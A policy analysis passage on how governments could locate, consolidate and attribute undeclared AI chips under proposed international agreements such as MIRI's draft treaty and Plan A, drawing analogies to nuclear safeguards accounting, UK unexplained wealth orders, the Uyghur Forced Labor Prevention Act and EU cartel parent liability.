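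A limit this low is hard to enforce from outside. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100e, but it is unclear whether they could find sites of 1,000, and sites below 100 might be quite difficult to find. At the power needs given earlier, 16 H100s draw about 19 kilowatts, less than twenty average American homes use. A government looking for the smallest registrable clusters would have to rely on owners' reports, sales records, interviews with technicians and, if it suspected concealment, the police.

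### Moving chips to monitored sites

After finding the chips, governments would consolidate them in declared facilities. A large data centre could stay in place and in private hands, as long as its government and international inspectors monitored it. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move its chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft's supporters consider consolidation necessary because today's chips lack the security features for reliable remote monitoring.

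Consolidation would make attribution easier for the chips it covered. If an inspector found an unexplained workload at a monitored site, the owner and operator would be on record, and the inspector could ask them for the tenant's name. The inspector would have no comparable record to start from for chips that never reached such a site.

Governments would have the duty to find those chips. Each state would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100e and detect new clusters, and it could legally require owners to report their clusters. A state that searched properly but missed a cluster would therefore have a good argument that it had complied. If it had instead promised that its territory contained no undeclared clusters, it would be responsible for every cluster that a private owner hid.

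In the imagined region, the government would have to trace the 100,000 undeclared chips through importers, sellers and data centre operators. It might ask the large developer and the other tenants for their contracts, but it would still be responsible for finding the chips. It would also have powers the developer lacks, such as requiring a provider to open its customer accounts.

Governments could consolidate chips in stages, starting with data centres above 100,000 H100e in the first ten days, then those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but it would also give the owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them. A chip missing at the end might have been missing from the start or disappeared during the process, so an early count of sales would be essential.

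### Why MIRI added a memory limit

Many small sites can share one large training run over the internet, as the contributors to Covenant-72B did. The original draft already treated chips as one cluster if their owners networked them to work together, or if the links between them exceeded 25 gigabits per second. It therefore prohibited secret distributed runs above the training limit, but inspectors might not have recognised them. Each site could be small enough to need no registration, and if an inspector found a site, its owner could deny any connection with the others.

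MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a member of the institute reviewed the research on distributed training and simulated much larger networks than anyone has built. In April 2026 MIRI responded by adding a memory limit. A cluster would need registration if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it computed more slowly than 16 H100s.

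Memory matters because a site has to store the model it is helping to train and the intermediate results. Chips differ in how much memory they have for a given speed, so the old limit allowed some small sites to have far more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. According to MIRI's simulation, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run and requires five times as many sites.

The extra sites make detection more likely. Suppose a country has a million buildings that could house such a cluster, and inspectors visit 1,000 of them at random. If a secret network occupies 1,000 buildings, the inspectors have about a 63% chance of reaching at least one. If it occupies 5,000, the chance is over 99%. More sites also mean more technicians, any of whom might report the operation.

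MIRI's figures show that the change makes evasion more expensive but not impossible, although MIRI describes it as closing a loophole. An organiser could adapt by making each site smaller, and inspectors who visited one would still find a lawful number of chips. They would need evidence linking it to the others, such as network traffic, which an organiser can disguise. Without that evidence, they would know that the site held a few chips, but not what they were used for.

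The definition could also cover people who break the rules by mistake. If two universities with 12 H100s each linked their machines for a joint project, they would have a registrable cluster of 24, perhaps without realising it. An inspector who saw the traffic between them would be right to ask about it, and might find that they had simply not known to register. A sensible first response would be to require them to register the cluster.

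### Inspections on suspicion

Under a challenge inspection, one state can demand to examine a particular site in another. In MIRI's draft, the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could inspect sites at random or because a party suspected a secret training run there. A suspicious power reading or an informant's report might therefore be enough to open an inquiry. The draft's supporters want a low threshold for inspections because outsiders could find little evidence of a secret cluster before going in.

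Suspicion would lead to a visit, which would burden the site's owner, but much less than a penalty would. The proposal's heavier measures, such as sanctions and visa bans, are meant to put pressure on states. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* mention destroying consolidated chips only as a step that might become necessary if a state kept violating the treaty.

Random visits would also make suspicion less damaging, because customers and investors could not treat each visit as an accusation if inspectors regularly visited ordinary data centres. Inspectors would learn how often innocent sites have discrepancies, which they would need to know before treating a discrepancy as evidence of cheating.

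The hardest case is when a government and its companies hide chips together. The government could leave a data centre out of its national count, tell customs officers to ignore a shipment and instruct the police not to investigate. The notes on If Anyone Builds It acknowledge that international oversight of the national count might fail if a state deliberately undermined it, and rely on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections as further safeguards.

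These are sensible safeguards because none of them depends on the suspected government's own records. But intelligence agencies may be unwilling to reveal how they learned about a site, so the accused state might have to answer a claim it cannot examine. An inspection can settle the claim without exposing the source, but only if inspectors reach the site before anyone empties it.

The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, would start with two members, the United States and China, and they are also the states most able to run a large secret project. If the United States accused China of hiding chips, the council would have no members besides the accuser and the accused. The draft allows other states to be added, which could help, but the United States and China would have to agree to give them a say.

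### How many chips Plan A expects to miss

Plan A also starts with an agreement between the United States and China. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the two countries would control the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They would then move nearly all of the existing chips to "whitesites", data centres that each side can audit. They would find most of these chips at large data centres and look for the rest in the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that they could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

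The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, and that the United States also carried out its policies competently. The range is an 80% interval, so the supplement presumably leaves about a one-in-ten chance that China could hide more than 1.4%.

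The number of chips in that share depends on the world total. Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is a reasonable starting point. It is close to the April 2025 projection in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which started at 10 million H100e and multiplied the total by 2.25 each year. At that growth rate, 20 million at the end of 2025 would become about 45 million a year later.

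| World total | 0.1% hidden (H100e) | 1.4% hidden (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million, sold by the end of 2025 | 20,000 | 280,000 |
| 45 million, projected for the end of 2026 | 45,000 | 630,000 |
| 200 million, assumed in the scenario for the start of 2029 | 200,000 | 2.8 million |

Based on the 2025 total, the top of the range is about the size of Colossus 1, and the imagined region's 100,000 chips would be 0.5% of the world's capacity if they were H100s. Even the bottom of the range would be significant for training. In 16-bit format at 40% utilization, 20,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in about five months. With 280,000 H100s, reaching 10²⁶ would take ten or eleven days.

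Alexander at one point applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, which would make the hidden amount much smaller. China had about 2.8 million H100e, including capacity rented abroad, according to ChinaTalk's April estimate. If American inspectors had located 98.5% of that, about 42,000 H100e would remain hidden. But the supplement's range is a share of the world total, and its upper end, 280,000 H100e, would be about a tenth of China's capacity.

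The estimate is also more precise than any public count of the world's chips. Epoch AI's double counting of Oracle's chips alone produced an error more than three times the top of Plan A's range. The two governments would need much more reliable records to notice that 1.4% was missing.

The range describes how much one determined government could divert, not how many chips somebody has already hidden. A negotiator can use it to judge how much risk remains after an agreement, but it cannot be used to identify who holds a particular missing chip. Many chips might be hard to locate for innocent reasons. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could readily declare. The other 1%, about 200,000 H100e on the 2025 total, would include small companies and universities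 as well as anyone trying to hide.

### Whether hiding chips would pay

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to progress slowly because it would have so little computing capacity. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a project with 1.5% of the world's capacity would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The scenario's branch on a Chinese covert project gives it a less than 10% chance of success and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

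A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disagrees, arguing that slowing the United States could itself benefit China, so China might sign the deal and run a secret project even if the project would probably fail. This objection is persuasive if China expects to lose little by trying, since a low chance of success would not then deter it. How much it would lose depends on the chance of being caught and on what the other side would then do.

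Hiding chips could also be easier for a government than for a company. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably give covert projects more computing power and knowledge than outsiders could obtain. Plan A's estimates allow for a Chinese government that cheats as much as it can, and its safeguards are meant to work even then. So the rival state is suspected of hiding unlocated chips even before there is evidence against it, but this suspicion affects how each side plans and is not a finding that the other has cheated.

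The plan also addresses whether an evader could avoid AI chips altogether. According to Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), training one leading model on consumer devices would take about 5–10% of the world's current phones and computers. No government could recruit so many in secret. Under the plan, a cap or a change to the design of consumer devices would be considered if their production roughly doubled.

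### Who would answer under Plan A

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the other countries would verify the results, with no single world regulator. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove what code they were running.

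If a company kept chips outside this system, its own government would naturally be the one to act against it, and another country would raise the matter with that government. The rule for resellers would help establish who last held the chips, because each approved sale would leave a record. A buyer whose chips had disappeared would have to explain what happened to them and could reasonably be held responsible. A developer that only rented other chips nearby would have no purchase to explain.

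The plan is much less clear about what one government could do if it suspected another. Chips at the monitored sites would eventually run software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time, and cruder switches would be used until that software was ready. Each country could therefore disable the other's computing capacity, but would have to expect the same in return. Supporters and critics call this mutually assured compute destruction.

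*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique first published on its author's blog, argues that Plan A lacks a procedure for settling disagreements before they reach that point. It cites an episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The critique compares this unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from a contest of power.

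One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include. The author said that even with little structure, transparent research and the mutual threat would be better than the present situation, and that the team would welcome a better procedure. The critic answered that the lack of a better procedure could prevent the deal altogether, since each government would be putting its economy at the mercy of its main rival.

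The critic is right that Plan A is missing a procedure, and the omission matters when chips may be hidden. The United States might find a 0.5% gap between sales records and China's declared sites, and Plan A does not specify whether that would justify a question, an inspection or a shutdown. MIRI's draft at least gives the suspicious state an option short of punishment, the challenge inspection. Plan A already includes routine inspections, so it could add a similar step with few other changes.

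False alarms would be especially dangerous under a mutual threat. The critic points out that nuclear deterrence benefits from radar stations that can detect missiles and that each side knows the other has. A dangerous advance in AI might be recognised only once experts agreed it was happening, and they often disagree. Missing chips would be similarly hard to interpret, because either a duplicated sales record or a secret data centre could produce the same gap. A leader under pressure might not wait for an audit to find out which it was.

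A shutdown would also affect the wrong people. If the United States halted China's chips because it suspected a secret government project, Chinese hospitals and businesses would lose the AI services that ran on those chips, while the project could continue on chips outside the monitored sites. The threat of a shutdown may discourage a government from cheating, but carrying it out would do little to stop a hidden project.

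### What inspectors might take away

Verification could let each side learn the other's secrets. Scher and colleagues concede that MIRI's agreement risks leaking sensitive information, but they accept the risk because they consider a race to superintelligence worse. The risk is serious for the companies involved, because a rival state's inspectors could learn how they train their models.

Under Plan A, inspectors would record the data entering and leaving a data centre and re-run a sample of the work on a separate machine. If engineers limited that machine's outgoing connection to 1,000 bits per second, stealing a trillion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers would take about 250 years. But someone could still send out a 5,000-word description of a new training method in about four minutes, so the limit would not keep training methods secret.

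The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres without revealing their secrets. Its author published it early to let engineers and diplomats point out mistakes, so a government could not yet rely on it.

The critic of Plan A also fears that governments could read almost everything people ask AI systems, because inspectors would have physical access to the traffic. The plan provides for some services that store no user data, but the critic notes that it caps the fully protected part at 100,000 H100e worldwide. The plan's author replied that the system would still work with a much larger protected share. This concession is useful because users' conversations would seldom help establish who owned an undeclared chip.

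For training methods, Plan A takes the more radical step of requiring companies to publish their research, so that inspectors could take away little that was not already public. But a covert project could read the same publications. The AI Futures Project therefore wants progress at monitored sites to come mainly from adding chips instead of from better methods, which a covert project could copy. This works only while powerful AI needs a great many chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover a learning algorithm efficient enough for modest hardware. If they did, even the 20,000 H100e at the bottom of the range might be more than a covert project needed.

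## How other fields treat unexplained holdings

Plan A has no agreed procedure for a 0.5% gap between chip sales and declared sites, but nuclear inspectors have handled similar gaps since the 1970s. Other authorities face related problems. British courts hear cases about people who own property they seem too poor to have bought, American customs officers inspect goods that may come from forced labour, and European competition authorities pursue parent companies that deny controlling a subsidiary in a cartel. Nobody wrote these rules for AI chips, so this report applies them to computing capacity only by analogy, though researchers on AI treaties have also drawn the nuclear comparison.

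| Rule | Trigger | What the rule presumes | Who must answer | What evidence rebuts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | A shortage larger than measurement error explains | Nothing automatically, but a state risks a report to the UN if inspectors cannot rule out diversion | The state | Corrected records, new measurements, access for inspectors |
| Unexplained wealth orders (UK) | Failure, without reasonable excuse, to answer a court's questions about a property | That the authorities may recover the property | The person who holds it | Proof that the money was lawful |
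| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (US) | Goods from Xinjiang or from a listed company | That forced labour went into them | The importer | Clear and convincing evidence of no forced labour, or proof that the goods come from elsewhere |
| EU competition law | A parent owns all, or nearly all, of a subsidiary that broke the rules | That the parent had decisive influence over it | The parent | Evidence that the subsidiary made its own decisions |

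### Measuring what is missing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Each plant's operator keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and measures the stock from time to time. Material unaccounted for (MUF), as the IAEA (2022) defines it in a glossary of safeguards terms, is the difference between the stock that the accounts imply and the stock that the operator finds:

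MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and has 204 kg at the end:

MUF = 200 + 800 − 790 − 204 = 6 kg

Somebody may have taken the missing 6 kg, or the scales and chemical tests may be slightly off. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 0.5% when a plant of this type closes its accounts, which is 4 kg if the percentage applies to the 800 kg received. Inspectors traditionally treat a result as significant when it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero, which here means 8 or 12 kg. The missing 6 kg would not be significant by either threshold.

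A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but more missed thefts. The table shows the trade-off for a loss of 8 kg, the amount of plutonium that the IAEA assumes might be enough for a state to make a bomb. The false alarms include apparent gains as well as apparent losses.

| Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm at an honest plant | Chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg (two standard deviations) | 4.6% | 50% |
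| 12 kg (three standard deviations) | 0.3% | 16% |

A thief can take amounts small enough to pass for measurement error, so the IAEA also adds up each plant's MUF over several periods and looks for trends. It warns that an operator could adjust entries such as waste or discards, which it calls "MUF tuners", until the accounts balance. The owner of diverted chips could similarly write them off as broken, so an inspector would want to see the broken chips.

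By this test, the gap in the imagined region is significant. If the agency's margin of 30,000 chips is one standard deviation, the missing 100,000 are 3.3 standard deviations from zero.

### Counting fuel assemblies and counting chips

Some "material unaccounted for" (MUF) is normal at nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids, because nobody can measure them exactly. At a site that only stores countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA investigates any nonzero figure. Chips are countable items with serial numbers, so a monitored data centre should be able to account for every one.

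Inspectors would not need to check them all. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items on the list, D is the number missing and β is the acceptable chance of missing the problem. Suppose a data centre lists 1,400 racks of 72 chips and has secretly sent 70 of them elsewhere. For a 90% chance of picking at least one missing rack, inspectors would have to look for only 46. Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centres could have used the same method, provided that Megaspeed had first given a location for every chip it imported.

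Computation is harder to account for because it has to be estimated, much like the amount of liquid in a tank. At the 90-day site described earlier, Meta's utilization range of 38% to 43% would make the estimate uncertain by about 6% either way. The IAEA expects a standard deviation, which is not quite the same as a range, of 0.2% at an enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 4% at a store of nuclear scrap. With figures as uncertain as those for computation, the alarm level would have to be high, and an operator could hide a lot of computation below it.

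### What the IAEA does before it alleges diversion

Inspectors first compare the plant's records with one another, with the state's reports and with their own measurements, looking for an innocent cause such as a copying mistake. The IAEA also matches the shipper's records with the receiver's, much as a regulator could match a chip owner's declaration with its tenant's. If two plants might be lending each other material so that inspectors count it twice, the IAEA can inspect both at the same time.

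When a large difference remains, the IAEA classifies it as a possible anomaly, a category that also includes a state's refusal to let inspectors in. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which may cover places and information that routine inspections do not. It has to consult the state first.

As a last step, the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, can report a state to the UN Security Council if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators wanted a realistic standard of proof because inspectors will probably never find a finished weapon. For the same reason, diversion includes removing material "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA does not have to prove that anyone was building a bomb.

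This comes close to making a state prove its innocence, but Carlson does not think the Board can conclude that the purpose is a weapon just because it does not know the purpose. In his view, the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and the IAEA must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. By 2022 the Board had found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Six cases in three decades suggest that the Board does not turn ordinary measurement errors into accusations, though they cannot show how many diversions inspectors missed.

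A state has to answer for unexplained nuclear material because it agreed to. Under the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use within its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. Carlson points out that the duty not to divert extends to undeclared material, because otherwise a state could escape the treaty by declaring nothing. The IAEA therefore does not need to find out which official or company took the material.

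A treaty on AI chips could also make each government responsible for unexplained capacity on its territory, though MIRI's draft would require only a reasonable effort to find hidden clusters. Unlike a government that signs such a treaty, a developer that rents chips in a region has made no commitment about other operators' chips there.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think AI agreements could be verified about as well as past agreements on civilian nuclear energy if they resemble them. They expect rules about what a computation may do to be harder to verify, because a state cannot yet credibly show which rules its data centres follow. Even a complete count of a state's chips would not show whether their use follows the rules, whereas accounting for all its plutonium would also show that none of it is in a bomb.

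### Orders to explain property in Britain

An unexplained wealth order, available in the United Kingdom since January 2018, requires someone to explain how they obtained a particular property. The High Court in England and Wales can make one if it has reasonable cause to believe that the person holds the property and that it is worth more than £50,000. The person must also be a foreign politician or official, or have a suspected connection with serious crime. The agency seeking the order also needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person's lawful income could not have paid for the property. Macfarlanes' *Enforcement success* notes that, since 2022, a reasonable suspicion that unlawful conduct paid for the property has been enough in place of this last condition.

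CMS's *Latest UWO judgment shows that the checks and balances* says that Parliament deliberately set these hurdles low, even though an order has the onerous effect of reversing the burden of proof. The agency can apply without telling the owner, so the judge may at first hear only the agency's side.

The presumption that the property is recoverable arises only if the person fails to answer the order without a reasonable excuse. The agency can then try to take the property in civil proceedings, where the presumption holds unless the person disproves it. Someone who does answer, even unconvincingly, avoids the presumption, and the agency then has to decide whether it can prove its case. According to the Home Office, prosecutors generally cannot use the answers in a criminal trial, but a false or misleading answer can lead to prison or a fine.

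The presumption therefore applies only if the court has reason to believe that the person holds the house, and the person had a chance to explain how they paid for it but did not. Owners usually know how they paid for a house, so their silence supports an adverse inference.

A rule on chips could work the same way for anyone known to have received them. Megaspeed imported its chips, so a court could order it to state where each one is and who rents it. If Megaspeed refused, it would be reasonable to presume that it still controlled the missing chips. The agency could not meet even the low threshold for an order against the large developer in the imagined region, because it has no reasonable cause to believe that the developer holds the undeclared chips.

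### The houses in the Baker case

In May 2019 the National Crime Agency (NCA) obtained three orders over London properties that Outer Temple Chambers' *McMafia Orders Back for an Easter Special* values at about £80 million. The NCA argued that the houses had been used to launder the criminal proceeds of Rakhat Aliyev, a Kazakh who died in an Austrian prison in 2015. Offshore companies and foundations held the houses, and two of the orders named Andrew Baker, the president of two of those bodies.

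On 8 April 2020 Mrs Justice Lang discharged all three orders. The 36 Group's *National Crime Agency v Baker* (2023) summarises her reasons. The NCA had not properly investigated obvious lines of enquiry, and it had made unreliable assumptions about where the purchase money came from. A complex offshore structure is not by itself a ground for believing that someone set it up for a wrongful purpose. The houses ultimately belonged to Aliyev's former wife and their son, and the NCA had been too quick to assume that the money was Aliyev's. National Law Review's *Not So Fast* reports that the Court of Appeal then refused the NCA permission to appeal.

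The NCA was right that the houses were expensive and their ownership obscure, but it mistakenly attributed the money behind them to the most notorious member of the family. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by attributing missing chips to the best-known developer in the area. It might also read too much into complicated contracts. A developer that rents through several resellers may be hiding a training run, or it may be buying capacity wherever it is available.

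Agencies have used the orders sparingly. *Proving the Dough* (Clancy, 2020) counted four investigations that had involved them by July 2020. In 2023–24 agencies applied for two orders and obtained one, according to a statement by the security minister (Jarvis, 2024, *Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022*). Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that in 2024–25 they obtained all five they applied for, four for the NCA and one for the Serious Fraud Office.

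By April 2026 two of those five had produced results. The Serious Fraud Office's case led to the sale of a property for £1.1 million, and the NCA reached a settlement in another, according to Jarvis's *Unexplained Wealth Orders* (2026). The Home Office's *Unexplained wealth order annual report* defends the orders by citing two investigations that recovered almost £10 million and £14 million. Spotlight on Corruption's *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025) argues that the orders have not lived up to their political ambition. The numbers support that criticism, although they leave out orders that succeeded by producing an honest answer rather than a recovery.

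### Goods from Xinjiang

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act applies a much broader presumption. Since June 2022, US law has presumed that forced labour went into any goods from Xinjiang, in north-western China, or from companies listed by the US government, as Ropes & Gray's *Recently Released UFLPA Enforcement Statistics* (2023) explains. The presumption also covers goods made elsewhere with parts or materials from those sources. Customs officers can detain these goods without any evidence about the particular factory.

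The importer can get its goods released by showing that the Act does not apply, because nothing in them came from Xinjiang or a listed company. If something did, the importer must instead show that nobody used forced labour to make it. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics* gives the standard for this proof as "clear and convincing evidence", the same as for employers under California's SB 53. Since 21 January 2026, importers have had to submit both kinds of request through an online portal.

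Customs stopped 3,237 shipments worth $961 million in roughly the first nine months, according to Ropes & Gray. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) put the total by early 2026 at more than 18,000 shipments worth about $3.81 billion. Customs stopped about 7,325 of these in fiscal year 2025, over 50% more than the year before, and released only about 6.5% of them, or fewer than 500.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. Holland & Knight (2026) reports 17,651 detentions and 10,959 refusals of entry from the start of fiscal year 2025 to April 2026. If those dates and Troutman's count for 2025 are both right, customs detained about 10,300 shipments in the following seven months. That conflicts with Holland & Knight's own statement that enforcement continued at about the previous year's level, and Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026)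 describes recent detentions as "comparatively subdued". The 17,651 detentions probably cover most of the period since 2022. If so, customs has refused entry to about 62% of the shipments it detained over that period.

The low release rate does not show how often the presumption is right. Troutman points out that Customs does not publish how many shipments it released because the importer rebutted the presumption and how many because the Act never applied to them. An importer with legitimate goods may also decide that tracing every component costs more than the shipment is worth, and sell it in another country. The statistics would not distinguish those goods from goods made by prisoners.

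Evidence about how production works in the region links the proved fact to the presumed one. Congress acted on reports that the Chinese authorities run labour programmes there that people cannot safely refuse, and independent auditors can hardly work there. A product's origin is therefore some evidence of how it was made.

Like the region rule in the chip example, the American act starts from a place, but it uses the place only to infer how the goods were made. It doesn't need to infer who is responsible for them, because the importer has already presented them at the border. The American foundry presumption doesn't need to either, because the foundry is about to ship the chip in question. A rule that attributed a region's chips to a named developer would need evidence that chips there usually end up with that developer. Such evidence can exist for a single site, as it does for Amazon's Indiana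 campus and Anthropic, but it probably doesn't exist for a whole region with many tenants.

The Act does set a precedent for demanding records from other companies. An importer of solar panels may have to trace the silicon back through suppliers it has never dealt with, and Troutman reports that customs now looks at complicated products with many components. The importer can make the documents a condition of the deal, as a chip supplier can under the American remote access rule. A developer could do the same with the companies that rent it chips, but not with an unrelated provider.

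### Parent companies in European cartels

In European competition cases, regulators and courts often have to decide whether a parent company is liable for its subsidiary's conduct. The European Commission fined Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, and several of its subsidiaries over a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. The parent argued that it should not be liable, but the European Court of Justice (2009) ruled against it in September 2009.

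The court confirmed that a parent that owns 100% of a subsidiary can exercise decisive influence over it, and presumed that the parent does. The Commission has to prove only the ownership, and the parent must then show that the subsidiary decided its own conduct on the market. A parent that fails to show this is liable even if it took no part in the cartel, because the law treats the two companies as one economic unit. The Court of Justice of the European Union has said the presumption covers a parent that owns "all or almost all" of a subsidiary's capital.

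Parent companies very rarely rebut the presumption. There seems to be no official count, but even their best-known victories did not establish that a subsidiary was independent. The industrial gas company Air Liquide, for example, offered evidence that its subsidiary Chemoxal ran its own business, and the Commission replied only that the evidence was insufficient. Soulier Avocats explain that the EU's General Court annulled the decision against Air Liquide because the Commission had not given its reasons. The court did not assess the evidence. The oil company Elf Aquitaine won on similar grounds in 2011. That year the General Court accepted a rebuttal from Portielje, a foundation that owned most of a removals company, but the Court of Justice overturned the ruling in 2013.

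The small number of successful rebuttals could mean that parents nearly always control the companies they own. It could also mean that the proof is almost impossible to provide, since a parent that really left its subsidiary alone may have few documents to prove it. The Air Liquide ruling at least requires the authority to read the parent's evidence and explain what is wrong with it, a duty that would be useful for an AI regulator too.

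Sole ownership is a strong link because the owner can appoint the directors, approve the budget and replace the managers. The owner also has the minutes and instructions that would show whether it used these powers. Computing capacity often has this kind of link because companies own chips through subsidiaries. For example, Megaspeed owns Speedmatrix, and Alibaba owns Apex. If Alibaba owned all of Apex, and investigators proved that Apex had broken a rule, a similar presumption would make Alibaba responsible for the breach.

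The presumption extends liability only from a subsidiary to the parent that owns it, and only once the authority has proved the subsidiary's breach. It would make SpaceX liable for a breach by either SpaceXAI or Cursor, but it would not be evidence that Cursor had used SpaceXAI's chips. Amazon's minority stake in Anthropic is far too small to trigger the presumption, so a regulator would have to prove Amazon's influence another way, for example from a contractual right to veto Anthropic's decisions.

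## Whether a presumption against a named developer would be accurate and fair

In European cartel cases, a parent company must answer for the conduct of a subsidiary it owns, but the large developer in the imagined region has no such link to the 100,000 undeclared chips. None of the laws, export rules and treaty proposals described so far would assign those chips to it, and no other law or published proposal appears to do so. A rule that did would therefore be hypothetical. In the version considered here, an agency would have to prove that a region has unexplained capacity and that one developer has declared more chips there than anyone else. The law would then treat the undeclared chips as that developer's unless the developer proved otherwise.

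### The case for the rule

A developer knows which chips it has used and holds the rental contracts, payment records and training logs, while the agency may have only customs totals and a satellite image. If the agency has to prove every step, a developer can rent through resellers and shell companies, say nothing, and avoid attribution whenever the agency can't trace the chips to it. A presumption would remove the advantage of staying silent.

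The rule might also lead large developers to enforce declaration. A company that expected to be blamed for undeclared chips near its own would prefer to rent from providers that declare everything, and a developer that signs contracts worth tens of billions of dollars can demand that its providers do so. The few developers of this size can also afford auditors.

This argument is convincing for records that a developer has. But a developer has records of the missing chips only if it used them, and whether it did is the question. An innocent developer is silent about the chips because it doesn't know about them.

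The rule could also encourage concealment. A smaller rival could hide 20,000 chips, and the largest tenant would be presumed responsible for them. Because the largest tenant is whichever has declared the most, every large developer would have a reason to declare a little less than its competitors. A developer that expected to lose the case anyway would gain little by declaring honestly.

### How often the rule would name the wrong company

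Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If undeclared chips were distributed like known ones, an agency that named OpenAI based on its size alone would be wrong about 85–90% of the time. Naming Google DeepMind, which may have had about as much capacity, would be similarly unreliable, and naming any of the other three leading developers would probably be wrong more often.

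Better evidence would raise the chance of being right. The standard way to calculate by how much is Bayes' rule, in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

A starting probability of 12.5%, the middle of Epoch AI's range, means odds of 1 to 7.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | Chance that the claim is true |
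|---|---|
| 1 (the evidence is irrelevant) | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 18% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 20 | 74% |
| 133 | 95% |

To make the claim more likely than not, the evidence must be more than seven times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Open renting in the same region would be much too weak. For example, a developer might rent openly in 90% of the regions where it uses hidden chips and in 60% of the regions where it uses none. Its open renting would then be 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, which would raise the claim's probability to only 18%.

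A sublease for the cluster in the developer's name would be much stronger evidence. If investigators would find one at 80% of the clusters the developer secretly used and 4% of those it did not, the sublease would be 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the probability would rise to 74%. A starting probability of 10% would give 69%, and 15% would give 78%. These percentages for finding evidence are invented, and a real agency would have to justify its own. It would also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, for instance when two newspapers repeat one leak.

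The accuracy and fairness of the rule also depend on how many chips it attributes to the developer. Suppose the missing chips are in ten clusters of 10,000, and the developer has an independent 12.5% chance of being the user of each. There is a 74% chance that it uses at least one cluster, but only about one chance in a billion that it uses all ten. On average, it would have 12,500 of the 100,000 chips. An agency that presumed the developer had all of them could therefore be right that it was hiding some, but attribute eight times the average number to it.

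### Why undeclared chips may be different

A worldwide share may be the wrong starting point for the imagined region, where the developer rents 60% of the declared chips. If it also used 60% of the undeclared chips, a presumption that it used any given one would be right more often than not, which meets the usual civil standard of proof. This calculation is the most favourable to the rule, and it assumes that the developer left the same proportion of its chips undeclared as everyone else did.

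| Share of its own chips that the developer failed to declare | Missing chips that are the developer's |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 5% | about 6,000 |
| One third | 60,000 |
| 45% | about 98,000 |

The 60% figure appears only in the third row, where the developer and its neighbours have each hidden one chip in three. To choose a row, the agency would have to know how honest the developer was, which is what it is trying to find out.

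A large developer may account for less than its share of the unexplained capacity because it is likely to have lawyers who handle its declarations. Its landlords may also declare the same chips, in which case the agency would find an omission when it compared the two declarations. Small cloud companies, warehouses and research laboratories are more likely to miss a filing through carelessness.

A large developer's share might be higher among deliberately hidden clusters with the fast networks that training needs than among missing chips in general. A developer planning a run just above a legal threshold may have a strong reason to hide its chips from an AI regulator, while a film studio has little. The agency could replace some of this guesswork by investigating a random sample of gaps and recording who had the chips, though building such a record would take years. If the largest tenant was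 responsible for four out of fifty sampled gaps, 8% would be a better starting figure than any market share.

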